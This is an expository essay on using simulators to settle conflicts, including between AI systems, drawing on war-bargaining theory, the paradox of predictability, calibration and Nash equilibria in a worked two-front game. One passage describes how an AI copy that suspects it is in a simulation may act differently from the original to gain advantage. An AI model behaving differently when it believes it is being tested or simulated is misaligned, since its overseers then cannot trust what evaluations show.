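# Simulating an Opponent Whose Strategy Depends on the Simulation

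## What is a simulated settlement, and how can the simulation change the opponent?

In a simulated settlement, two sides that would otherwise fight over something agree on a procedure for predicting how the fight would go, then divide the disputed thing according to the prediction. The procedure is called the simulator, and its output, usually each side's probability of winning, is called the verdict. The idea grew out of work on war by political scientists and game theorists. People who study conflict between advanced AI systems have since taken it up, because such systems might be able to model one another much better than governments can.

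A simulated settlement can fail because one side distrusts the simulator, lies about its weapons, or keeps the prize after losing. Even if none of that happens, the simulator has to predict what an opponent would do, and that may depend on the simulator itself. In that case, there may be no correct verdict to find.

### Why both sides lose by fighting

Wars destroy lives and wealth, and the people who start them generally know this. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war would end in. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war.

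In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can force a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if the prize is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B.

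Fearon found two explanations of war most convincing. States have private information about their strength and resolve and good reasons to bluff about it, and they often cannot bind themselves to a deal. A simulator is meant to address the first problem by replacing two rival estimates of p, the chance of victory, with one shared estimate. The two sides can still settle if they disagree about p, as long as the gap is smaller than the costs they would avoid by not fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreement to be especially likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two parties may analyse the same information very differently.

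Fearon allowed, with less conviction, for a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not be split. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, answered that both sides still have a better option than war. He treats war as a lottery that destroys part of the prize. If A would win with probability 0.7 and the fighting would ruin a tenth of the territory, war is worth 0.63 to A and 0.27 to B. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting is worth 0.7 and 0.3. According to a study Fearon cites, Mafia dons have shared out construction contracts among families by lot for about this reason. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which parties to a contract dispute will prefer to a lawsuit if their chances are roughly the same as in court.

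That last condition matters a lot. The simulated settlement is attractive because it has the same odds as the real conflict with smaller losses, so somebody has to know what those odds are.

### The simulated conflict

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, adapts Powell's argument into an example that includes a simulator. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first would win a war with probability p, and a war would cost each country c. If both fight, the first expects pd − c and the second (1 − p)d − c. If one surrenders, the other gets the whole territory.

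Now suppose both countries trust a war simulator in which the first country wins a fraction p of runs. They run it once and award the territory to the winner. The first country then expects pd and the second (1 − p)d, each c more than it would expect from fighting. With d = 100, c = 10 and p = 0.6, fighting is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, while the simulated fight is worth 60 and 40. If the territory can be divided, they could equally well split it 60 to 40 instead of letting one run decide.

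Both sides gain from the simulator only if they would otherwise have fought a real war. A country with a 5 percent chance of winning expects 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 from a real war, so it does better to surrender and get 0. In a simulated war, without the loss of 10, the same country expects 5 and will never surrender. Its strong neighbour, which would have taken the whole territory unopposed, now expects only 95. What a country would do in a simulated war can therefore differ from what it would do in a real one.

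On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, people informally arrived at much the same proposal. In the thread *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one participant held that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, because they would agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion. Another replied with Fearon's obstacles, emphasizing private information. Where war is a real possibility, each side does well to exaggerate its strength and guard its secrets. The reply to this proposed a simulated settlement, in which two AIs could pick another procedure that predicts the outcome, such as a war in 1 percent of the universe or a simulated war, and bind themselves in advance to accept the result.

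The same participant immediately worried that writing the situation as a formal game might not help, because the two AIs might not be using the same game. The other participant sketched a model that could test the idea, but neither solved it. In the model, one side privately knows its cost of war, and both may agree to reveal information before they bargain. Another commenter thought a neutral arbiter would need so much information, and so much control over both sides' resources, that the two AIs would practically have to merge before they could begin.

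These worries are about secrecy and cheating, but the post that opened the thread started from the claim that an agent cannot fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself. The exchange about simulated war never returned to this claim, though it seems to raise the more serious problem. If neither side can fully understand the other, it is hard to see who could build the simulator. Another forum post, *Freeing Thucydides*, grants that inspecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system) does not by itself reveal how the model will behave. It argues that an agreement needs only enough verification, and that AIs could achieve this by jointly training a successor or holding their weights in joint custody. That may well be right about how to narrow down an uncertain p, but it assumes that p exists.

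### Where the probability comes from

Clifton's and Fearon's examples both take p as given. Fearon wrote that rational states may disagree about their chances, but should know that "there can be only one true probability" of victory. This is plainly true of a coin, which has the same bias whoever forecasts it. A war is less like a coin because its outcome depends on what the two sides choose to do. Powell made this dependence more explicit by treating the dispute as a game in which both sides have all the relevant information, and defining p as the probability of winning when both play an equilibrium of that game.

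In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each side gets depends on what both sides do. A strategy is one side's plan for every situation that might come up in the game. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other side. A mixed strategy includes chance, as when a goalkeeper dives left or right at random, with a 60% chance of going left. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, when each is a best response to the other, so that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

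Games also differ in how much the players' interests clash. In a constant-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Any other game is general-sum. Most conflicts are general-sum because both sides can end up worse off.

General-sum games are a problem for Powell's definition because they can have several equilibria with different winners. Clifton gives the standard example, Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses 10, and if both swerve, nobody gains or loses. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred meetings. A simulator that has to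 name the winner can therefore justify choosing either driver. Powell mentions games with several equilibria only in a footnote, where he says there is no compelling theory of which one the players would reach.

### An attacker, a defender and two fronts

Even a game with a single equilibrium can be awkward to simulate. For example, an attacker and a defender dispute a prize worth 100 to each, and fighting costs each of them 10. The defender has enough troops to guard only one of two fronts, North or South, and the attacker strikes at one. They choose at the same time. The table gives the attacker's probability of winning in each case and each side's expected payoff after costs.

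| | Defender guards North | Defender guards South |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes North | 0.3 (attacker 20, defender 60) | 0.9 (attacker 80, defender 0) |
| Attacker strikes South | 0.6 (attacker 50, defender 30) | 0.2 (attacker 10, defender 70) |

The two payoffs add up to 80 in every cell, so the game is constant-sum once fighting starts. If the sides settle peacefully, they share 100. The choice between fighting and settling is therefore general-sum, and the extra 20 is the reason to settle. Neither side's payoff falls below zero in any cell, so neither gains by surrendering, and each side only has to choose where to go.

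No pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. If the defender guards the North, the attacker prefers to strike South, which wins with probability 0.6 rather than 0.3. If the attacker strikes South, the defender prefers to guard the South, which lowers the attacker's chance to 0.2. The attacker then prefers to strike North, which wins with probability 0.9, so the defender prefers to guard the North again. The only equilibrium is mixed, and in it the attacker wins with probability 0.48.

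The simulator could report one of the four numbers in the table or a fifth from the mixed equilibrium. If both sides' strategies were already fixed, it would only have to look up the right cell. The choice is harder with a reactive opponent, one whose strategy changes with the simulation, its verdict, or the mere expectation of being simulated. This can happen in at least four ways, which raise different problems.

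### How the simulation reaches the opponent

The simplest way the simulation can change the opponent is for the opponent to learn the verdict before it acts. Such a verdict is a revealed prediction. Suppose the simulator models each side as making one move and reports 0.3. All four numbers in the table are different, so anyone who knows the table can tell from that number that, in the simulation, the attacker goes North and the North is guarded. The attacker would then prefer to go South.

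Even if both sides honour the verdict and no one fights, the attacker has a complaint. The settlement was supposed to give it what it would have got by fighting, but if it fought now, knowing the verdict and with the defender still in the North, it would win six times in ten. The defender can answer that in a real war there would have been no verdict, or that it would have moved its own troops too. Signing the agreement before anyone runs the simulator would stop the attacker from backing out, but it would not show that 0.3 was the right number. The two sides disagree about whether the simulator should predict a fight in which neither has seen a forecast or one in which both have.

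An opponent that can read or run the simulator is in a stronger position than one that can only react to a single number, because it can use the simulator to predict its rival's move and build that prediction into its own strategy. If only the defender has this access, it learns where the attack is coming and guards that front, so an attacker that has to make a definite move does best to strike North and wins with probability 0.3. If only the attacker has access, the defender does best to guard the North, and the attacker strikes South and wins with probability 0.6. The attacker's chances double even though the armies and the ground are the same. When both have access, each side's move depends on the other's, and the simulator has to predict two sides that are both consulting it.

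AI systems could plausibly use strategies that take the other side's strategy as an input. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes agents that bargain through programs, each of which receives information about the other's program. One example program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two cannot agree.

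If the opponent is an AI system, the obvious way to simulate it is to run a copy. But a copy clever enough to wage the war may also be clever enough to suspect that the war isn't real. In a real war, the country with a 5 percent chance of victory would surrender, because by fighting it would lose 10 for a prospect worth 5. Its simulated copy, once it suspects that it is in a simulation, has no such losses to fear and can win something for the original by holding out. It therefore fights on, and the simulator reports the odds of a war that would never have taken place. This problem doesn't appear in the two-front game, because the losses from fighting are 10 in every cell and so don't affect the choice of front. When some ways of fighting cause greater losses than others, or one side might give up, the copy and the original can have different incentives.

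Finally, an opponent may choose its strategy long before anyone runs a simulator, because it expects someone to. The weak country could sincerely and irrevocably commit to fighting any invader, however much it would lose. An accurate simulator will then predict that the country fights, and the settlement will give it an expected 5 instead of the 0 it would get by surrendering. The country has become more stubborn because it expected to be simulated, and since the settlement prevents the war, it never suffers the losses of fighting.

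DiGiovanni's model includes a phase before bargaining for manoeuvres like this one. An agent can commit itself never to accept less than half, for example, or hand its later decisions to a successor built to follow a particular decision theory. It can also decide what it lets itself find out. Suppose one agent wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Its rival might hurry to lock in a high demand first, hoping that the agent will see the demand and give way. If the agent closes the channel through which it would learn of the demand, it removes the rival's reason for making it. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky, because the rival may do the same. An agent can therefore respond to being predicted by refusing to look at its rival, and if both refuse, each may commit to a demand that the other has never seen. The model does not assume that the two sides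 will end up in an equilibrium, whereas Powell derived p from that assumption.

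## Can an opponent falsify every prediction made about it?

In the two-front game, an attacker that learns which front the simulator expects it to strike gains by striking the other. In the 1960s philosophers asked whether an agent that wanted to escape prediction could defeat even a predictor that knew everything about it and kept the prediction secret. They were interested in psychology and free will, but anyone who wants to simulate a reactive opponent also needs the answer.

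### Working out the prediction and doing the opposite

Scriven began the debate with *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He started from published forecasts that defeat themselves, and noticed that a prediction can do this without being published. When an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record, the driver can tell what the insurer expects, and may prove the insurer wrong by driving more carefully. An agent might even work out a prediction that nobody has hinted at, if it knows what the predictor knows.

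Scriven called an agent contrapredictive if it values surprising the predictor more than any difference between its options. He thought this was common in war. The attacker in the two-front game is contrapredictive towards anyone who passes predictions to the defender. It wins with probability at most 0.3 if it strikes the front the defender expects, and at least 0.6 if it strikes the other.

His argument supposes that a predictor tries to infer an agent's choice from some body of information. The agent has the same information and enough time to draw every conclusion from it before choosing. Suppose the information implies that the agent will go North. The agent works this out, knows that the predictor expects North, and goes South, so the information implied something false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain a falsehood or imply no prediction. Giving the predictor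 more information doesn't help as long as the agent has it too.

Allowing for the agent's contrariness and predicting the opposite does not help the predictor, because the agent can work out that prediction too and do something else again. Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to answer another objection, that if we knew everything about a person, that person would have to do what we predicted. Someone with no special knowledge guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that he has never defied the all-knowing prediction is 1 in 1,024.

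Scriven allowed that a predictor could succeed by using information that the agent doesn't know the predictor has. He advised such a predictor to save its secret for a high-stakes occasion, because using it will reveal it. A simulator in a settlement can hardly rely on this, because both sides have to accept its procedure beforehand and are unlikely to accept one that depends on data hidden from them.

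### Two calculations that cannot both finish

A year later, Lewis and Richardson argued in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had relied on an unstated assumption that the predictor and the agent could both have enough time. The agent, whom they called the avoider, needs enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation. But if the predictor doesn't also have enough time to finish, Scriven has only described a predictor that was too slow. How much time each needs depends on how much the other uses, because each has to follow the other's reasoning.

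Suppose, for illustration, that following a calculation always takes slightly longer than doing it. Then a predictor with eleven hours can predict an avoider with ten, and an avoider with twelve hours can avoid a predictor with eleven, but no pair of time limits lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson called the claim that some pair does the Compatibility Premise. They rejected it without proving it false, because they saw no reason to accept it and thought that its leading to Scriven's conclusion was a good reason to reject it.

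Without the premise, Scriven's argument still shows that for every predictor there is some avoider that can escape it, but Scriven wanted the much stronger claim that some avoider can escape every predictor. Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider that delays its choice until its calculation finishes. It would escape any predictor with a finite limit, but a predictor with no limit could wait too, and then both would calculate forever. In a war somebody has to move eventually, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

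Their reply applies only to predictions that the predictor keeps secret. They agreed that an avoider who hears the prediction will do something else, which takes no calculation. A simulator with a large enough speed advantage might therefore predict a reactive opponent in private, but that advantage doesn't help once the opponent hears the prediction.

### A program that reverses its predictor

Scriven remarked that it is easy to program a computer to be contrapredictive. Doing so gives an exact version of his argument that doesn't depend on motives or on what anybody knows. Let P be any program that reads the text of another program and reports which front that program will strike. Let D be an attacking program that runs P on D's own text, then strikes South if P reports North and North if P reports South. (There is a standard way to give a program access to its own text.) If P never reports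 anything, D never moves. So any predictor that always answers is wrong about at least one program that always moves.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Turing used one to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst explains the parallel with Scriven's problem. If a machine could answer every such question, we could build a second machine that uses the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the first predicts it will stop and stopping if the first predicts it won't.

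D defeats P, but not every predictor. Anyone can predict D by running it and waiting, which takes slightly longer than running P because D runs P and then does a little more. So the diagonal argument proves the weaker claim that Lewis and Richardson accepted, that for every predictor there is an opponent that avoids its prediction. If D has to act by a deadline, it also needs a computer fast enough to finish running P before then, so the argument depends on computing power.

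The same problem arises in game theory when the players are machines, and *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore 1988) explores what it involves to model rational players this way. Suppose the attacker and the defender in the two-front game are programs that can read each other's text, and someone claims to have written a perfectly rational attacker, one that always moves and always plays a best response to what the defender's program will do. We can write a defender that runs this attacker on the defender's own text and guards whichever front the attacker chooses. The attacker then strikes a guarded front and would have done better at the other. It has not played a best response, so no attacking program can be perfectly rational against every defender.

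The defender in this example aims only to hold its territory, not to prove a predictor wrong, and predicting the attacker is the best way to hold it.

### Predictors inside and outside the conflict

According to Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, speed of calculation does not matter. They distinguish a predictor outside the universe, which knows everything and affects nothing, from a predictor inside it, whose prediction is a physical event with effects of its own. Let A be the agent's action and P the inside predictor's prediction, each either 0 or 1. If the universe is deterministic, earlier conditions fix both. The outside predictor makes a separate prediction, P*, which can always equal A because it isn't part of the universe and has no other constraint. The inside predictor needs P = A, but nothing guarantees that the two fixed values match.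 When the agent sees P and does the opposite, A = not-P, so a correct prediction would need P = not-P, which is impossible.

A predictor can know what the agent will choose and still be unable to print a correct prediction. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that the predictor prints 0 by default when it finds no solution. Everyone, including the predictor, then knows that the agent will choose 1, but if the predictor printed 1, the agent would choose 0. Whether the prediction fails also depends on how the agent responds to it, since an agent that always chose the printed number would make any prediction come true.

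They insist, against Lewis and Richardson, that the predictor must commit to a prediction at a definite time before the action. Otherwise, a fast predictor could wait until its opponent had no time left to react, which would hardly count as predicting.

A war simulator that publishes its verdict isn't an outside predictor in this sense, even if a neutral party owns it, because both sides can respond to the verdict as they would to a troop movement. Keeping the verdict secret might not prevent this. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an agent can act against a prediction without seeing it if it can get enough information to calculate the prediction itself. An attacker with a copy of the simulator can do that, and two sides that have to trust the same simulator will probably both want to inspect it.

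In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) imagines a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light will flash, then flashes the other. The box is easy to build, and easy to predict when somebody else supplies the input. A predictor fails only when it has to feed in its own prediction. To get the answer right, it would have to predict its own prediction, revise it in light of that, and so on without end. Extra knowledge and computing power make no difference, because the box acts after the prediction and in response to it. A weak and simple opponent can therefore defeat a sophisticated simulator, as long as it receives the prediction before it acts.

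Ismael also argues that a perfect predictor cannot exist inside the universe. To be certain of the future, it would have to know every force that could affect the outcome and know that there were no others, which nobody inside the universe can establish. Dorst replies that this explains too little. A predictor might correctly guess that its list of forces was complete, and even if it then calculated correctly, the box would still prove it wrong. Dorst's objection seems sound to me for war simulators, where missing intelligence about the two armies cannot be the whole reason a published verdict fails.

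In a 2021 article, Victor Gijsbers constructed an example of the paradox that depends on undecidability, which means that no program can answer a problem in every case, as with Turing's problem. He claimed that undecidability lies behind every version of the paradox. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) replies that the example works but rejects the general claim, because nothing is undecidable in some clear examples. For instance, a predictor can have the right answer stored in its memory and be unable to reveal it without making it wrong. Rummens also thinks the conditions in Gijsbers's example are too artificial for it to show much about how people respond to predictions in ordinary life.

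The dispute affects whether a simulator gains anything by withholding its prediction. If the trouble comes from revealing the prediction, the simulator can have the right answer as long as it withholds it. If the opponent is a program like D, which runs the simulator itself, withholding the prediction doesn't help, because the simulator has no right answer to withhold. Rummens's argument is stronger on the general claim, since a box with two lights can defeat a published prediction without computing anything difficult. Real opponents also face deadlines, which remove undecidability in the strict sense, because a separate and fast enough computer can run any program up to the deadline and record what it has done.

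### A forecast that never settles

Neither side in the two-front game cares about proving the simulator wrong, yet no forecast of definite moves stays correct once it is published. Suppose the simulator assumes one particular move for each side and publishes the attacker's resulting chance of winning. Both sides read the forecast, and the simulator corrects it for any change of move that either would then make. The table lists the corrections in order, starting with the attacker striking North and the defender guarding it.

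| Published chance that the attacker wins | Moves behind the forecast | Side that would now change its move | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Attacker North, defender North | Attacker, to South | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | Attacker South, defender North | Defender, to South | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | Attacker South, defender South | Attacker, to North | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | Attacker North, defender South | Defender, to North | 0.30 |

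After four corrections the simulator is back where it started, and it will keep cycling because the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Rummens and Cuypers write the general problem as P = f(P), where f(P) is what will happen once the agent has seen the prediction P. A prediction is correct only if f leaves it unchanged, and in this game f changes all four predictions.

A faster simulator would only cycle through the same four forecasts faster. It would report 0.30 if it stopped after 1,000 corrections and 0.60 if it stopped after 1,001. If the sides divided the prize of 100 according to its forecast, the attacker would get 30 in the first case and 60 in the second, though nothing about the war would differ. The four forecasts average 0.50, which differs from the 0.48 of the mixed equilibrium, and the only reason to accept that average would be that it lies in the middle.

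The race between predictor and avoider occurs here too. If both sides read the forecast of 0.30 and reason ahead through the same steps, the side that goes exactly one step further gets what it wants.

### What randomising buys

Either side can escape the circle by choosing its move at random. Scriven treated this as the avoider's fallback when it couldn't work out the prediction. If the avoider picks among n options with equal odds, the predictor has only a one in n chance of being right, and a quantum device can make the choice unpredictable even in principle. An avoider that can work out the prediction does better, because it can falsify it every time.

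Scriven's military example resembles the two-front game. The Soviet Union can bomb New York or Los Angeles, and American missile defences have a 75 percent chance of stopping the attack if all of them are in the right city. If the Soviet Union chooses at random, the defence succeeds 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of the time. Adding three more cities as possible targets reduces this to 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 percent. The Soviet Union might lose something by attacking a smaller city, but Scriven thinks the gain from being harder to predict would considerably outweigh that.

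If an opponent randomises, the simulator can't name its move but can still try to predict the odds. Scriven thought an avoider could falsify that prediction too, by choosing an option 100 − r percent of the time when told it will choose it r percent of the time. He seems to have overlooked that a forecast of 50 percent would still be correct under this rule. But a hostile opponent need not use a rule that lets any forecast come true. Whether there are odds that neither side wants to upset is a separate question.

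The simulator can randomise too. To see what it gains, we can use calibration, a standard statisticians often use to judge probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, events to which it gave a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, credit Dawid and Oakes with showing in the 1980s that no deterministic forecaster, meaning one whose next forecast is fixed by the record so far, can be calibrated against every possible sequence of events.

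Foster and Hart illustrate this with weather in which it rains exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 percent. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Since the forecasting method is deterministic, an opponent that knows the method can calculate each forecast beforehand and choose its action by the same rule.

Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise, but the paper proves that a forecaster that can randomise wins, by bringing its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies. This works even against a hostile opponent that adapts, provided the opponent can't see the random draw. In the usual set-up, which Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the opponent sees everything else the forecaster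 does. They also prove that the error of randomised forecasts shrinks in general no faster than 1/√T after T forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least a hundred times as many forecasts.

The forecaster has to hide very little. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* randomises between two forecasts that are very close together, so the draw hides only a small difference. Suppose the two are 49 and 51 percent. If the opponent sees the draw before choosing the weather, it can make it rain on every 49 percent day and on no 51 percent day, and both forecasts are badly wrong. If it has to choose the weather first, it can't treat the two kinds of day differently. When the opponent makes it rain most of the time, it will rain on most days of both kinds, so both forecasts will be too low and the forecaster can correct the error by raising them.

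Foster and Hart compare this to a mixed strategy in a constant-sum game, which protects a player only until the opponent learns which move the draw produced. A published verdict reveals the draw, so an opponent that can still act after reading it can spoil the forecaster's record again. Their earlier paper, *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), offers a partial remedy. It judges nearby forecasts together, so that days with forecasts of 49 and 51 percent count mostly as one group. A deterministic forecaster can guarantee this weaker kind of calibration even when everyone knows its forecasts in advance. However, an opponent that does one thing at 49 percent and the opposite at 51 barely affects the test result.

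Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent and is always right is perfectly calibrated, but so is one who says 50 percent every day. They suggest calling methods that guarantee calibration "backcasting" rather than forecasting, because these methods work by offsetting past errors, without any real knowledge of what will happen next.

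Calibration falls well short of what a simulated settlement needs. If many pairs of armies fought the two-front game and all of them used the mixed equilibrium, a simulator that gave 0.48 every time would be calibrated without predicting where any army would strike. The guarantee also covers a long series of forecasts whose outcomes everyone can see, but when a settlement works, the two sides divide the prize without fighting, so there is no outcome to check the forecast against.

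## Is there a forecast that stays true when both sides know it?

In the two-front game, each published forecast of definite moves gives one side a reason to change its move, so the forecasts go in a circle. A forecast that gives the odds of each move could escape the circle if neither side wanted to change anything after reading it. A forecast is self-consistent if it stays true when both sides know it and act on it. Economists looked for such forecasts long before anyone proposed settling wars by simulation, and one of them started from a detective story.

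### Holmes on the train to Dover

Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this as the start of a debate that ran through the twentieth century. Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing to the Continent on the train from London to Dover when he sees his enemy Moriarty on the platform. Holmes assumes Moriarty will hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man has to choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. If they meet, Moriarty kills Holmes. Holmes can reason that Moriarty expects him at Dover and get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can anticipate this and get off there too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover,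 and so on.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later solved the problem in their book on game theory, and Carter (1988) reviews their solution in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover alone and escapes. Moriarty should then go to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. Moriarty then expects 40 points whichever station Holmes picks, and the two men meet 48 percent of the time.

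In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. They also recalled Morgenstern's earlier suggestion of what amounts to a simulated settlement: the trip was unnecessary, because the loser could be determined before the start. Carter objects that Holmes ends up either dead or alive, that 48 percent describes his chances only before the journey, and that Holmes should insist on playing the game out. Carter is right that the theory doesn't name a loser. The odds favour Moriarty, and a settlement that declared him the winner would turn a 48 percent risk of death into a certainty. But if the two men drew lots with the same odds as the journey, Holmes would be no worse off and would have no reason to insist on playing.

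In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out that Doyle had given each man his more probable move and treated it as certain, so Holmes wins completely in a game that favours Moriarty. A simulator would make the same mistake if it replaced the probabilities of each side's moves with the single most likely move.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

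A forecast P is self-consistent if P = R(P), where R(P) is what happens once people have read it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) used this idea to answer Morgenstern's doubts about public forecasts in general, and Herbert Simon used it to answer them for election polls in a paper published that year. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) sums up the idea in much the same equation that Rummens and Cuypers use.

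Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Each point above 50 percent that a published poll gives her lowers her share by half a point, because some of her supporters stay at home. A pollster who keeps quiet can correctly predict 60. If he publishes 60, she gets 55, and if he publishes 55, she gets 57.5. But if he publishes 56⅔, her share falls by 3⅓ points, to exactly 56⅔.

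On a square graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The reaction curve, which shows the result each forecast produces, starts at the left edge, where it can't be below the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, where it can't be above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani, as well as Simon, relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts made up of several numbers.

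Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events already arise in private prediction, and that publishing the forecast adds no further obstacle in principle. But a correct forecast can exist that nobody can find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never learn it. The guarantee that a correct forecast exists also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

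### When the reaction jumps

The argument needs a curve without breaks. In a simple example from Perdomo, an event's probability is one point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50. The curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so every forecast is wrong, though only by a point. The forecaster can get round this as calibrated forecasters do, by randomising between two nearby forecasts. If it publishes 50 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half, the event happens 51 percent of the time after the first forecast and 49.1 percent of the time after the second. Overall, the event happens 50.05 percent of the time, which equals the average forecast.

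Reactions in the two-front game jump in the same way. Suppose the simulator publishes the probability that the defender will guard the North. If it is below 0.7, the attacker does best to strike North every time, and if it is above 0.7, to strike South every time, so a tiny change around 0.7 can reverse the attack. At exactly 0.7, the two fronts are equally good, so any probability of striking North is a best response. On the graph, these responses form a vertical line that fills the gap at the jump, and the curve can meet the diagonal again.

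John Nash used this idea in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. A player's best response jumps only where two moves are equally good, and there every mixture of the two is also a best response, so a generalised version of Brouwer's theorem applies. An equilibrium is a self-consistent forecast because neither side can gain by departing from it once both know it. The proof does not establish whether two agents would arrive at equilibrium beliefs without a forecast.

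Randomising also lets a predictor answer correctly about the contrary program, which gets a prediction of its own output and does the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an idealised predictor that can say whether a program is more or less than 50 percent likely to output 1. If the probability is exactly 50 percent, either answer is correct and the predictor may choose at random. For the contrary program, it gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and both answers are correct. In the paper's model, players use this predictor to choose their moves, and its answers are consistent exactly when the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

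### Solving the two-front game

Each side's odds must leave the other indifferent between its two moves. Otherwise the other side would have a definite best move, and the circle would start again. Let q be the probability that the attacker strikes North. If the defender guards the North, the attacker wins with probability 0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q. If the defender guards the South, the attacker wins with probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q. These probabilities are equal when q = 0.4.

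Let r be the probability that the defender guards the North. Striking North wins with probability 0.3r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.6r, and striking South wins with probability 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.4r. These are equal when r = 0.7. The attacker is most likely to win when the North is unguarded and it strikes there, but it strikes North less than half the time because the defender usually guards it.

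The table shows the attacker's chance of winning when each side makes a definite move or uses these odds.

| | Defender always guards North | Defender always guards South | Defender guards North with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker always strikes North | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Attacker always strikes South | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Attacker strikes North with probability 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

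An attacker that uses the odds in the last row wins with probability 0.48 whatever the defender does, and the defender can hold any attacker to 0.48 by using the odds in the last column.

### Why reacting doesn't help

With definite moves, the attacker's chance was 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which side could foresee the other's move. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that this gap disappears in every two-player constant-sum game with finitely many moves, once both sides may use mixed strategies. The most that one side can guarantee itself then equals the least that the other can hold it to, and this number, here 0.48, is the value of the game.

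This removes the advantage of reading the other side's program. Even if the defender finds the probability of 0.4 in the attacker's program and runs the simulator as often as it likes, the attacker will still win with probability 0.48. The defender gains only if it sees the outcome of the random draw before it chooses a front. The theorem also means that the simulator doesn't have to choose among equilibria, because all equilibria of a constant-sum game have the same value.

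The moves themselves remain hard to predict. The most likely combination, an attack on the South while the defender guards the North, happens only 42 percent of the time. A simulator with Conan Doyle's mistake built in would treat it as certain and report 0.6.

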